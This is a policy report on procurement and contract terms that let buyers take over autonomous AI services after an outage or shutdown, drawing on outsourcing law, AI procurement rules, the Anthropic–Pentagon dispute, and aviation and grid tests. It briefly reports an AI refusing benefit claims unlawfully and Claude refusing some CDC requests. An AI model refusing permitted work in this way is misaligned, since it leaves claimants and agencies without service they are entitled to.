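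Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions in November 2025, covering human oversight and the risks of using outside suppliers. MAS guidelines don't have the force of law, so they can encourage a takeover test but can't require one. The proposal's most useful idea for takeover is that a firm should judge each use of AI partly by "reliance", along with its impact and complexity. A bank that still has 50 people deciding loans alongside its AI system relies on it less than a bank that has kept five, even if both bought the same system from the same vendor. The bank with five would have reason to apply stricter controls, and could start by finding out how many loans those five people can decide in a day.

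## Exit, continuity and step-in terms in government outsourcing

Bank supervisors mostly influence a vendor through the bank, but a public body signs the contract itself and can include any lawful term the vendor will accept. Governments have long contracted this way for services run by people, such as hospital cleaning and prisons. The British government's template for large contracts now includes a yearly continuity test that the buyer supervises and a right for the buyer to take over the service. These terms work best when somebody on the vendor's staff knows how to do the job.

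### How Carillion's services kept running

Carillion, a British construction and services company, went into liquidation on January 15, 2018. Its employees cleaned hospitals, cooked school meals and maintained prisons under about 420 public contracts. A liquidator normally shuts a company down and sells what is left. But the government gave the Official Receiver, the public official running the liquidation, money to keep Carillion's staff working while its customers found new suppliers. Construction stopped at two unfinished hospitals, but most day-to-day services continued. By August, nearly 14,000 people, about three-quarters of Carillion's British workforce, had moved to new employers.

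The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's handling of the collapse of Carillion*, published that June, estimated the cost to taxpayers at £148 million. The Construction Index's *Cost of Carillion collapse to taxpayer put at £148m* reported that the liquidation would cost £522 million in total, including £50 million for PwC, the accounting firm that helped manage it.

The Cabinet Office, which oversees government contracting, had six months to prepare for Carillion's collapse. It began contingency planning soon after the company's first profit warning in July 2017. But it received only 65 plans from 26 public bodies, fewer than it wanted, according to Value Match's *National Audit Office Investigation into the Governments Handling of the Collapse*, a repost of the audit's findings. Public bodies without a good plan still had their cleaners and cooks, who knew the work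 and kept coming in because they were still being paid.

A government could rescue a bankrupt AI vendor in the same way, perhaps for less money, by paying a few engineers and the bill for the AI model. This would work only if the developer kept supplying the model and the buyer still trusted it. Government funding wouldn't have restored Fable 5 in June 2026, and it wouldn't help an office that had stopped its AI for making unlawful refusals.

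### Resolution planning

The government's response to Carillion's collapse included the Cabinet Office's *The Outsourcing Playbook*, which later became *The Sourcing Playbook*. One of its 11 key policies is resolution planning, in which a supplier explains in advance what its failure would mean for public services. According to the law firm Gowling WLG's summary, *Cabinet Office outsourcing the key policies*, suppliers of critical services and those that depend heavily on public work must provide this information at the outset and keep it up to date.

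The UK government's *Schedule 22 (Service Continuity Plan and Corporate Resolution Planning)* (2025) requires the supplier to list its public contracts, describe how the companies in its group depend on one another, and provide financial information. If it can't get this material approved within four months, the buyer can end the contract. A supplier is exempt while it or a parent company has a very high credit rating (AA- or better, for example) and isn't in financial distress.

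This would help an official work out which services a bankruptcy threatened, but not whether anyone could do the work without the AI. A small vendor owned by a highly rated technology company might not have to provide the information, though its AI could still fail or do harm.

### A yearly test that the buyer supervises

The Cabinet Office's *Model Services Contract* (2025) is a template for complex services, generally those worth more than £20 million. Under Schedule 22, the vendor has 40 working days from when the contract takes effect to submit a plan for continuing the service through disruption, disaster or insolvency. The buyer can reject the plan.

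The vendor must test the plan "not less than once in every Contract Year" and after any major reconfiguration of the service. Each test takes place "under the supervision of the Authority or its nominee", so an official or an outside expert can watch. Within 20 working days, the vendor must report the outcome, any failures and how it proposes to fix them. The buyer can then require the vendor to fix the failures and retest by a reasonable date, "at no additional cost to the Authority". The buyer can also order extra tests, which it pays for unless the plan fails.

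DORA also requires a bank's vendor to test its contingency plans, but its list of contract terms doesn't make the bank responsible for observing the tests. The British terms would suit the benefits office. If a vendor replaced its human caseworkers with AI halfway through the contract, the office could call that a major reconfiguration and expect a new test. The schedule also allows the parties to set performance measures for the fallback, so they could include the office's minimum of 300 urgent claims a day.

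However, the vendor tests a plan it wrote itself, so the test may involve only machines, as under DORA. If the office wants the test to involve people, it has to make sure the plan includes them. It would do best to ask for this in the specification, because the contract is already in force by the time the vendor submits the plan.

### Exit plans that nobody has to test

The template's rules for exit plans are less strict. The UK government's *Schedule 21 (Exit Management)* (2025) requires the vendor to deliver an exit plan within three months and review it every year, but doesn't require a yearly test. The plan must cover ordinary exits and emergency exits, which are generally those with less than six months' notice. For an emergency exit, it must allow for the possibility that the vendor can't help fully.

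In an ordinary exit, the buyer can ask for this help for up to 24 months after the contract ends, and can extend it to 30. The vendor may have to train the buyer's staff, run the old service alongside the new one, and write a record of unfinished work. A caseworker could use that record to see which claimants the AI had already paid in part, but a vendor that collapses suddenly may never write it.

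The Cabinet Office's *Contract Management Playbook* (2026) tells departments to plan the exit before they award a contract and to start the exit process 12 to 18 months before the contract expires. It warns that "if exit is only being considered near contract end, it is too late." It also acknowledges that government has undervalued contract management, which led to a "let and forget" culture.

That admission makes it likely that many exit plans are out of date, but auditors don't appear to have published figures on how many are current or how often departments take over a failing service. The nearest evidence is the shortage of plans for Carillion, but that concerns only one supplier, which was already in trouble when the Cabinet Office asked for the plans.

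The US federal government asks for less in the 1991 text of its standard continuity-of-services clause, FAR 52.237-3. When the contract expires, the contractor must train its successor and, if the government gives written notice, help with the transition for up to 90 days. It must provide enough experienced staff to maintain the service, let as many as practicable stay on the job, and release those who agree to join the successor. The government pays the reasonable costs. The clause requires no rehearsal and is written for a contract that expires while the contractor is still there to help. The government began rewriting its procurement regulations in 2025, so a buyer should check which text its contract contains.

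### How a buyer steps in

A step-in right lets the buyer take over the service, or appoint someone else to run it, when the vendor fails. Unlike in an exit, the contract continues and the buyer expects to hand the service back. The Home Office's *Model Services Contract* (2026), which it signed with PA Consulting in January, is a current example of how this works.

A buyer can step in only when something triggers its right to do so. The UK government's *Schedule 1 (Definitions)* (2025) lists six triggers, including a vendor's breach that materially prevents or delays the service, a serious safety risk, and the buyer's need to carry out a legal duty. The buyer can also step in if it considers the situation an emergency, even if the vendor has not breached its obligations. This is useful when an AI system is running normally but doing harm. An office that believed the AI was refusing claims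 unlawfully could step in to carry out its legal duties without first getting the vendor to agree that anything was wrong.

The buyer then sends a notice stating which services it wants to control, why, from what date, for roughly how long, and whether it needs access to the vendor's premises. The step-in clause sets no minimum notice period. While the buyer controls those services, the vendor doesn't have to provide them.

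The cost arrangement works less well for an autonomous service. The buyer deducts its step-in costs from the vendor's usual charges. If the vendor employed 100 caseworkers, those charges would roughly cover the buyer's cost of replacing them. Suppose instead, using invented figures, that the benefits office pays an AI vendor £150,000 a month and that a caseworker costs £4,000 a month. Restoring the full service with 100 caseworkers would cost £400,000 a month, leaving the office £250,000 short even if it paid the vendor nothing. Twenty caseworkers deciding only urgent claims would cost £80,000, which the charges would cover.

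To hand the service back, the buyer sends another notice with an end date. At least 20 working days before that date, the vendor must submit a plan for resuming the service for the buyer's approval. The buyer must also be satisfied that the vendor can do the job. For an AI service, the buyer would want to see that the vendor had fixed the fault and could incorporate the decisions people had made in the meantime.

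However, if an event outside the vendor's control causes the failure, the buyer can't step in because of that failure while the event lasts. A vendor might rely on this exception if a government ordered the developer of its model to withdraw it. The vendor would lose that protection to the extent that a prudent provider should have foreseen and avoided the problem, or that the vendor had failed to follow its own continuity plan. Since the loss of Fable 5, a vendor would struggle to argue that such an event was unforeseeable.

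The Ministry of Justice stepped in at Birmingham prison in August 2018, after inspectors found severe violence and widespread drug use. The security company G4S had run the prison since 2011. The ministry sent in its own governor and about 30 extra officers, and moved out 300 prisoners. It had planned to stay for six months but never handed the prison back, and in 2019 it ended G4S's contract.

The ministry ran more than 100 other prisons, so it had experienced governors and officers to send. Most of the staff at Birmingham also stayed. A benefits office that stepped in at an AI vendor would have the same legal right but might find only servers and a few engineers, and the model's developer could refuse to deal with the office.

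### When there is no workforce to transfer

When a British public body changes suppliers, the workers often move to the new one. The TUPE regulations of 2006 normally transfer an organized group of employees automatically if its main purpose is to do that client's work. The employees keep their existing terms, though any of them can refuse to move. If a supplier employed 100 caseworkers to decide the benefits office's claims, the office could end the contract on Friday and have most of the same people deciding claims on Monday.

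The automatic transfer of staff to a new employer generally doesn't apply when the old employer is in liquidation. Carillion's workers could still move because new suppliers needed people to do the same jobs, so continuity depended more on the available workforce than on a legal right to transfer it.

The buyer of an autonomous service may not get even the vendor's engineers, and any it did get may never have decided a claim. If eight engineers maintain the AI for 30 customers, none works mainly for the benefits office, so probably none would transfer to it.

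The other exit terms have the same weakness. Schedule 21 gives the buyer access to people who worked on the service and are "still employed" by the vendor, but they are the engineers. The buyer's staff can watch the vendor at work, but they would learn little from watching an AI decide 2,000 claims a day. The vendor must also supply details of the past year's staffing requirements, and would truthfully report the share of eight engineers' time that the office used. None of this would help the office work out that it needed 100 caseworkers. The American clause likewise calls for "experienced personnel", whom an AI vendor may not have.

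A vendor could therefore comply with every exit term, giving the buyer a complete copy of its data and a set of manuals, and still leave it with nobody who knows how to do the job. A caseworker could learn some of the rules from the instructions given to the AI, but not the skill of applying them.

The template does give buyers one way to notice that a vendor's workforce is shrinking. Cabinet Office guidance describes a "virtual library" in which the vendor keeps the records needed to run and transfer the service, including staff lists with each person's role, skills and skill level. A buyer could compare these lists from year to year. If the number of caseworkers had fallen from 60 to 12, the buyer would know that the vendor no longer had the workforce the exit plan assumed.

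### What a standby team would cost

A buyer can fill this gap by keeping some of its own staff practiced at running the service or by paying a standby team. The cost depends mostly on how much of the service those people have to restore.

A caseworker costs the benefits office £4,000 a month, or £48,000 a year. Replacing 85 of its 100 caseworkers with AI saves £4.08 million in pay, and the vendor charges £1.8 million, for a net saving of £2.28 million. If the 15 remaining caseworkers have slowed to 15 claims a day each, the office needs 20 people to handle urgent claims and is five short.

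It could employ five more caseworkers and have the original 15 spend one day a month deciding ordinary claims without the AI. Or it could recruit five former caseworkers, retired or in other jobs, as reservists and pay them for the same monthly practice. The table assumes 220 working days a year and leaves out recruitment, equipment and any retainer for the reservists.

| Arrangement | Cost per year | Share of the £2.28 million saving |
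|---|---|---|
| 15 current staff and 5 reservists, practicing monthly | £52,000 | 2% |
| 15 current staff practicing monthly, and 5 extra employees | £279,000 | 12% |
| All 85 former caseworkers kept on | £4,080,000 | 179% |

Keeping everyone would cost far more than the AI saves, so a buyer that insists on restoring the full service with its own people has little reason to automate. A team for urgent claims is affordable in either form. The monthly practice would use about 3,600 of some 500,000 claims a year, so the AI would still decide nearly all of them.

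The reservists are cheap because they aren't guaranteed to come. Some will be on vacation or unable to leave another job, so the office might recruit ten to be reasonably sure of five, which would add about £13,000. The extra employees are more reliable, and when they aren't needed to decide claims they could work on appeals or check the AI's decisions. This would recover some of their cost, though checking wouldn't keep them in practice as well as deciding claims would.

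The vendor could instead provide the standby team and include the cost in its price, perhaps more cheaply by sharing one team among several customers. But the office couldn't count on that team if there were a widespread failure or the vendor went bankrupt, so it would still need its own people for an emergency exit.

A standby team is also easy to cut. After three years without a serious failure, a finance director may see the team as five extra salaries and a practice day that slows down appeals. If the team shrinks to 12 people, it can decide only 180 of the 300 urgent claims that arrive each day. The yearly test in Schedule 22 could expose that shortfall, provided the continuity plan relies on the team and the test requires its members to decide claims.

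## Human oversight and exit terms in AI procurement

General outsourcing contracts usually rely on the vendor having employees who can do the work. Governments have also written procurement rules and clauses specifically for AI, which call for human oversight, human intervention and a way to stop the system. But someone can watch an AI system and stop it without being able to do its work.

Some of these requirements get the buyer a document, such as a plan for switching the system off. Others get the buyer a design feature, such as a stop button, or a test of the AI system. The best evidence that people can take over the service would be a takeover demonstration, in which they run it without the AI system while observers judge them against measures set beforehand. None of the main texts requires a takeover demonstration, though several have a convenient place for a buyer to ask for one.

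### The stop button in the European clauses

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are voluntary draft terms that a public body can attach to a contract. "High-risk" is a category in the EU's AI Act that includes many systems for deciding who gets public benefits or loans. The Commission describes the clauses as a working document that doesn't reflect its official position, and leaves buyers fully responsible for how they use them.

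Article 7, on human oversight, requires the vendor to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when something is wrong and interpret its output. They must be able to override or reverse its decisions, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The vendor must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

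These are all design features, and a vendor could deliver every one of them to a benefits office where nobody can decide a claim. The most useful for takeover is the safe state, which the clauses don't define. A factory saw should obviously stop its blade, but it is less obvious what a benefits system should do when it has approved a claim and not yet ordered the payment. The office could define the safe state as having finished or reversed every payment the system started and produced a list of the claims still open. Caseworkers would need that list to take over.

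The vendor must test the system before delivery against measures and thresholds set in advance, in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. The test must show whether the system complies with the clauses, including the one on the stop button. The office could therefore ask the vendor to stop the system on the office's own network and check what happened to the claims in progress. This would be a valuable component test, but it wouldn't involve the caseworkers who would replace the system, because the clauses only require a test of the system itself.

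After delivery, the buyer can audit the vendor once a year and after any substantial modification. The vendor must open its premises and make staff available for interviews. The buyer pays the vendor's reasonable costs unless the audit finds that the vendor has failed to meet its obligations. An auditor could check that the stop button still works. But the clauses don't require the vendor to keep the service running with human staff, so the auditor couldn't fault the vendor for lacking such staff unless the buyer had added that duty.

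The vendor must hand over the logs it controls, which are the system's automatic records of what it has done, when the contract ends, but real-time access is optional. A buyer that leaves out this option may have no logs during an outage, when caseworkers need to know which claims the AI had partly processed. A buyer that plans to have people take over should choose real-time access, keep its own copy of the logs, and specify that they record every step on every claim.

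The clauses contain no transition period or step-in right. The Commission wrote them as a schedule to a larger contract, which would have to supply those terms.

### Blank annexes

Article 7 lets the parties list specific oversight measures in Annex F, which contains only a heading and a one-sentence instruction to describe the measures. Annex G, on accuracy, contains equally little detail.

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, has criticized the clauses since the Commission published a first version in 2023. Sanchez-Graells's *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* (2025) describes Article 8, which covers accuracy and cybersecurity, as "but an empty shell" because the annexes are supposed to contain all the substance. In 2023, Sanchez-Graells had criticized Article 7 and Annex F as well as Article 8, and called the whole set "primarily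 an empty regulatory shell".

Sanchez-Graells argues that most public buyers lack the expertise to fill in the annexes. These buyers will refer to a technical standard, negotiate the details with the vendor, or ask bidders to propose their own measures. In each case the buyer accepts rules that somebody else wrote, and vendors can make sure the rules are easy for them to meet. The few buyers with enough expertise to write good annexes would probably have written similar terms anyway. An inexperienced buyer might also attach the clauses and wrongly believe it had dealt with the risks.

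The Commission responds that buyers need to customize the clauses for each contract. This is clearly right for human takeover, because a single European minimum would be too low for some services and impossible for others to meet. The Commission could not know that one benefits office needs people to decide 300 urgent claims a day, or that a hospital needs them to start within ten minutes.

However, the Commission could still provide the headings and leave the numbers to buyers. Annex F could have spaces for the names of the people who would take over after someone pressed the stop button, how soon they would start, and how much of the work they would do. Sanchez-Graells recommends a library of well-developed options for each annex, which would help small buyers most, but would prefer a more ambitious solution in which an independent authority decides which AI purchases public bodies can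 make and certifies the standards behind them. For now, buyers have to write a takeover requirement into Annex F themselves, and unskilled buyers may not notice that it is missing.

### What the AI Act adds

Article 7 closely follows Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to build in the same kinds of oversight, including the stop button. Those providers must comply with Article 14 even if they refuse the model clause.

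Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Unlike most of these texts, it covers the people as well as the tools they use. But these people only have to be competent to oversee the system, and they may not be able to do its work themselves. If the vendor runs the service on the buyer's behalf, both may count as deployers, so the contract should settle which of them supplies these people.

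Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to believe that using it presents a serious risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The benefits office might therefore be legally required to stop its AI at short notice. The Act does not specify who would then decide claims, so the office would have to work that out itself.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027. In the meantime, a buyer that wants a stop button needs to ask for one in its contract, which makes the voluntary clauses more important.

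### American plans for discontinuing AI

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management policy for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI on April 3, 2025. The first, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), binds agencies, not vendors, and doesn't apply to national security systems. Its strictest rules are for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI used to decide claims for critical federal benefits is high-impact.

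OMB requires that if high-impact AI isn't performing well enough, the agency "must have a plan to discontinue its use" until it fixes the problem. If the agency can't reduce the risks properly, it must stop using the AI altogether. The plan doesn't necessarily have to cover how the service would continue without the AI, so an agency might be able to comply with a two-page procedure for closing accounts and notifying the vendor. OMB also requires agencies to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that fails its minimum standards. An official who wanted a plan to continue the service could argue that it isn't safe to stop paying claimants, but OMB doesn't define "safely discontinue".

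Agencies must also test high-impact AI before they deploy it. If they can't see the vendor's code or model, they can send the system questions and examine its answers. Human oversight must suit the use, and the AI must have a fail-safe "when practicable". OMB acknowledges that some safety systems have to act before anyone could approve their actions. These requirements cover the AI while it is running or stopping.

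Before deployment, an agency must also assess the AI's expected benefits against its existing processes, which could incidentally help with takeover. If a benefits office measures how many claims its caseworkers decide each day, how long each decision takes and how often they make mistakes, it has a baseline for judging a takeover exercise two years later. This information is easy to collect while people still do the work and very hard to reconstruct afterward.

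OMB also allows waivers, which could weaken the rules where an agency depends most on AI. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". If a benefits system fails to meet the standards and the agency has lost the people who used to decide claims, stopping the AI would stop payments, which gives the officer a strong argument for leaving it on. That argument would be weaker if tests had shown that staff could take over, because the agency could stop the AI and still pay urgent claims. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and the agency must publish a summary of it, so outsiders could at least ask why staff cannot do the work instead.

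The second memorandum, M-25-22 (*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*), covers purchasing. Under it, agencies should use contract terms on knowledge transfer and on the portability of data and models to protect themselves from lock-in, where leaving a vendor is very difficult or expensive. These terms mostly help an agency move to another AI product. An agency could try to use the knowledge-transfer terms to have its staff trained to do the work the AI does, if the vendor still employs anyone who can do it.

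### GSA's draft clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that agencies across the US government use to buy products and services. A clause in those contracts would apply to many more vendors than a voluntary template would. In March 2026, GSA circulated a draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

The draft required vendors to give the government a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability". Nearly all the detail that followed was about traceability. The system had to summarize the steps between a request and its answer, explain which model handled the request and why, and identify its sources. A caseworker could use such a summary to pick up a claim that the AI had left unfinished. But the draft didn't specify what a person should be able to do when intervening.

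Its terms on portability were much more precise. Vendors had to provide tools for exporting all government data in an open format, complete enough for another system to rebuild the records and the connections between them. A buyer should test the export well before the contract ends, because the vendor must then delete the government's data unless told otherwise, and any records missing from the export would be permanently lost.

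The March draft also required a vendor to make a reasonable effort, before replacing or discontinuing a model, to let the government try its successor alongside it for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. That is probably enough time to compare the two models on a few hundred old claims, but it isn't enough to find another vendor if the new model turns out to be unacceptable. If the benefits office needs 125 working days to find one, the 30 days cover only about 21 of them. Its 15 caseworkers would have about 177,000 claims waiting by the end of the 125 days.

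The draft let the parties change the portability and replacement terms for individual orders, so an agency could negotiate a longer period and a vendor could ask for a shorter one.

The government could also test the live system at any time and suspend it until the vendor fixed any performance problems. The vendor did not have to provide staff during a suspension. It had to pay reasonable decommissioning costs if the agency ended the contract because the AI breached the draft's rules on truthfulness and political neutrality. Those costs might include removing the software, but a buyer shouldn't count on them to cover caseworkers' pay.

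GSA published a revised version of its March draft as a proposed rule on June 17, five days after Anthropic disabled Fable 5. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) compare the two versions for the law firm Holland & Knight in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. The March draft covered AI systems in general, but the June version covers only large language models, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT. The clause would therefore not apply to a statistical system that scores benefit claims, even if that system decided every claim by itself. The June version also excludes products in which the language model is incidental to what the government is buying, and it replaces a flat ban on foreign AI with a list of criteria.

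The terms on exporting data remained, as did the government's rights to test and suspend the system. Letson and colleagues don't list the paragraph on human intervention as either changed or unchanged, so buyers should check the June text before relying on that paragraph.

The new version has stronger notice rules, which require vendors to give 30 days' warning before they discontinue or replace a model. In an emergency, they must notify the government immediately, then describe how they could fix or reverse the change. Neither rule would have given Fable 5's customers useful warning, because Anthropic disabled the model on the day of the government's order. The proposal also extends duties to companies further up the supply chain, including model developers, though contractors object that they don't control those companies' models.

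GSA accepted comments on the clause until August 3, 2026. The clause is a proposed rule and doesn't bind vendors, but an agency can already negotiate similar terms in its own contracts.

### Canada's contingency duty

Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* comes closest to requiring that a service continue. It applies to federal departments and sorts automated systems into four levels by the impact of their decisions. At the two highest levels, the department must have contingency plans or backup systems in case the automated system is unavailable.

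A department can meet the contingency duty with a written plan or a backup system, and its staff don't have to rehearse taking over. Oddly, the duty applies only at the two highest levels, where a person must make the final decision and the department therefore still has people who know something about the work. It doesn't apply at the two lower levels, which are the only ones where a system can decide alone. This makes sense for limiting the harm from a single bad decision, but an outage can affect thousands of people at once, and a week without small payments may be much worse than one small payment that arrives late.

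The table classifies the main duties in these texts.

| Text | Duty | Kind | Who must carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission clauses | Provide a stop button and oversight tools | Design feature | Vendor |
| European Commission clauses | Test before delivery, in the buyer's environment if asked | Test of the AI | Vendor |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Build in human oversight | Design feature | Provider of the system |
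| AI Act, Article 26 | Assign competent overseers | Staffing, with no set test | Deployer |
| OMB, M-25-21 | Plan to discontinue the AI | Document | Agency |
| OMB, M-25-21 | Test before deployment | Test of the AI | Agency |
| M-25-22 | Seek terms against lock-in | Document | Agency |
| GSA, March draft | Provide a means of human intervention | Design feature | Vendor |
| GSA, both drafts | Provide tools to export data | Design feature | Vendor |
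| Canadian directive | Have a contingency plan or backup system | Document or design feature | Department |

### When agencies had to stop using Claude

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the US government made its own agencies leave an AI vendor in 2026. The Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

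Many civilian agencies moved much faster than that, so theirs was a stressed exit. On the same day, GSA said it would suspend Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI platform for agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3. By the end of that week, the Treasury no longer had access to the models. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

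On March 2, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". This was sensible advice, but a good exit plan would already have listed both. An agency that starts looking for its dependencies after it is ordered to leave a vendor may discover some only when they stop working.

There is little public evidence of what replaced Claude. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, but that doesn't show how soon its models took over Claude's work. It is also unclear what civilian agencies used instead, or whether their employees took over any tasks. Employees who had used Claude as an assistant could presumably carry on without it, more slowly. An office that had let it decide claims alone would have been in a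 much worse position, so the episode is poor evidence that agencies could take over an autonomous service.

The exit did test two other protections, one of which was the vendor's help. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude, and the president threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't cooperate during the phase-out. Most buyers can't make such threats and would have to rely on their contracts.

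The other was control of the model. According to the California court, Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. If a developer withdraws its model, a buyer with a copy like this is better protected than Fable 5's customers were, but the copy doesn't help when the buyer is the one ordered to stop.

A model can also fail at only part of its work. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. In an autonomous service, similar refusals would leave a small number of cases for people to handle. Those cases might be the most sensitive ones, so an office might need an experienced specialist more than it needs 15 generalists.

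### The dispute in court

The government argues that the military must have full access to any AI in its sensitive systems, and that a technology company shouldn't control military operations. It also argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic to preserve the integrity of its models. Anthropic maintains that Claude isn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, that existing law doesn't address the surveillance AI makes possible, and that the government unlawfully punished it for its views.

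Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, under different laws. In California, the district court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* stopped agencies from enforcing the president's directive while the case continued. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused on April 8 to suspend the Pentagon's separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, reported in April that Anthropic could therefore work with other agencies but not on defense contracts. A civilian agency that had cut off Claude in March could bring it back a few weeks later.

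The two courts later reached opposite results. The California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor. The majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the Pentagon considered authorized, as Huamani reported.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

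A buyer has to decide who will do the work before a dispute like this ends. The Treasury had already lost access to Claude when Anthropic filed its lawsuits.

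## Sectors that require a live demonstration

Companies can meet most rules for banks and public buyers with a written plan, or with a test that a second machine can pass. Regulators of airplanes, power grids and nuclear plants make companies carry out the emergency procedure itself. A United Nations regulation on automated cars covers the moment when control returns from the machine to a person. These regimes give buyers of autonomous services some idea of what to ask for, and show how a company can pass a demonstration that proves little.

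### Emptying an airplane in 90 seconds

A company that designs an airliner with more than 44 passenger seats must show that everyone aboard a full plane, including the crew, can reach the ground within 90 seconds. Section 25.803 of the US aviation rules requires an "actual demonstration" unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts equivalent evidence.

Appendix J to those rules sets the conditions. The cabin is dark apart from the emergency lighting, and only one exit in each pair is available. Bags, blankets and pillows lie in the aisles. At least 40% of the passengers must be female, and at least 35% must be over 50. Three passengers carry life-size dolls in place of infants. Timing ends when the last person is on the ground.

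Much of the appendix is meant to prevent rehearsal. The maker can't practice the demonstration with the participants or even describe it to them, and nobody who has been in a similar one in the past six months can take part. People who normally operate or maintain the airplane can't pose as passengers. The maker chooses the exits, subject to the FAA's approval, but neither the passengers nor the crew know which ones they will use.

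If the evacuation takes 95 seconds, the maker can't use that test to get approval for that many seats. It can change the design and try again, or accept fewer seats. A pass normally remains valid while the design and seating stay much the same.

An airline that buys the plane then has to test its own crew. With no passengers aboard, flight attendants must open half the exits and have the slides ready within 15 seconds. In 2004 the FAA extended this smaller demonstration to airlines whose crews had already taken part in the maker's full one. Similarly, the vendor of a benefits service could show once that its stop function leaves every claim in a usable state, but each office that buys the service would have to test its own caseworkers, because they differ between offices.

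### Injuries and unrepresentative volunteers

Evacuation tests can hurt people. In October 1991, a fall during a test of the MD-11 airliner permanently paralyzed a 60-year-old volunteer. When Airbus tested its A380 in 2006, 873 people got out in 78 seconds, but one broke a leg and 32 others had minor injuries.

The FAA now lets aircraft makers begin evacuation demonstrations with the exits open and the slides inflated, as long as they account for the time a crew would need to prepare each exit. It can also accept analysis combined with testing instead of a demonstration if the data would be equally good. A maker that adds 12 seats to an approved plane might calculate the new evacuation time from the earlier demonstration and some tests of individual exits. This is reasonable when little has changed, but a benefits office couldn't assume that its staff had kept their skills two years after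 an exercise.

The volunteers also differ from real passengers. They must be in "normal health", and no children take part. When the FAA tested the effect of seat spacing in 2019 and 2020, it used about 720 volunteers, all able-bodied adults no older than 60. The agency's acting head later called the results useful but not necessarily definitive. The US transportation department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA lacked good data on current evacuation risks.

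In January 2024, a Japan Airlines A350 hit a coast guard plane while landing in Tokyo and caught fire. All 379 people on the airliner escaped, but they could use only three of its eight exits and took several minutes. The 90-second evacuation test is therefore a poor predictor of how long a real evacuation takes, and is more useful for holding every design to the same standard. A takeover exercise could mislead a buyer in the same way if the buyer treated one successful exercise as a prediction of what would happen in a crisis.

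### Moving the grid's control room

North America's electricity grid operators have to practice resuming control of a service that can't stop, which is the closest match to a takeover of an AI service. They work in control centers, where they balance supply and demand and direct power stations and transmission lines. If a fire or a computer failure disables a center, its operators have to take over again from somewhere else while the electricity keeps flowing.

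NERC, the body that sets reliability rules for the grid, has a standard for this. *EOP-008-2* requires each operator to have a plan for moving to a backup facility. The plan must state who has the authority to make the move and cover data, communications, power and security at the backup. The transition may take no more than two hours. FERC, the federal energy regulator, has approved the standard, so it is binding in the United States.

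An operator must also test the plan every year. The test must show how long the transition takes and then run the backup for at least two continuous hours. NERC's *Standard EOP-008-1* contains this requirement, and the current version, which replaced it, keeps the wording. The main center and the backup may not depend on each other. A vendor that offered two AI services running on the same cloud provider would fail an equivalent requirement.

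Most operators can use either their own backup facility or "contracted services", according to FERC's *Approvals of Reliability Standards*. A contractor needs certified operators to run the backup.

The yearly test has weaknesses as a model for an autonomous service. The company runs the test and documents the results itself, no outsider has to watch, and auditors usually read the records later. A company whose move took three hours would have to document that it had missed the two-hour limit, and fines for breaching a standard can exceed $1 million a day. The risk of a fine gives the company a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to repeat the test before recording anything.

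Two hours is also very short. Fifteen caseworkers who each decide 20 claims in an eight-hour day would together decide 75 in that time. The benefits office would learn that the caseworkers could log in and start, but not whether they could manage 300 urgent claims a day for four weeks.

The third weakness is that grid operators do the same job before and after the move, with similar computers. The test is good at finding missing data and confusion over who has authority, but it can't show whether people have lost skills, because nobody has stopped doing the work. The equivalent test for caseworkers would be to move them to another building where the AI still works.

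In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They could do this because the switches still had handles and the companies still employed people who knew the equipment. Moving to a second control room is easier, and doing it successfully would not have shown whether either condition was met.

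### Exercises at nuclear plants

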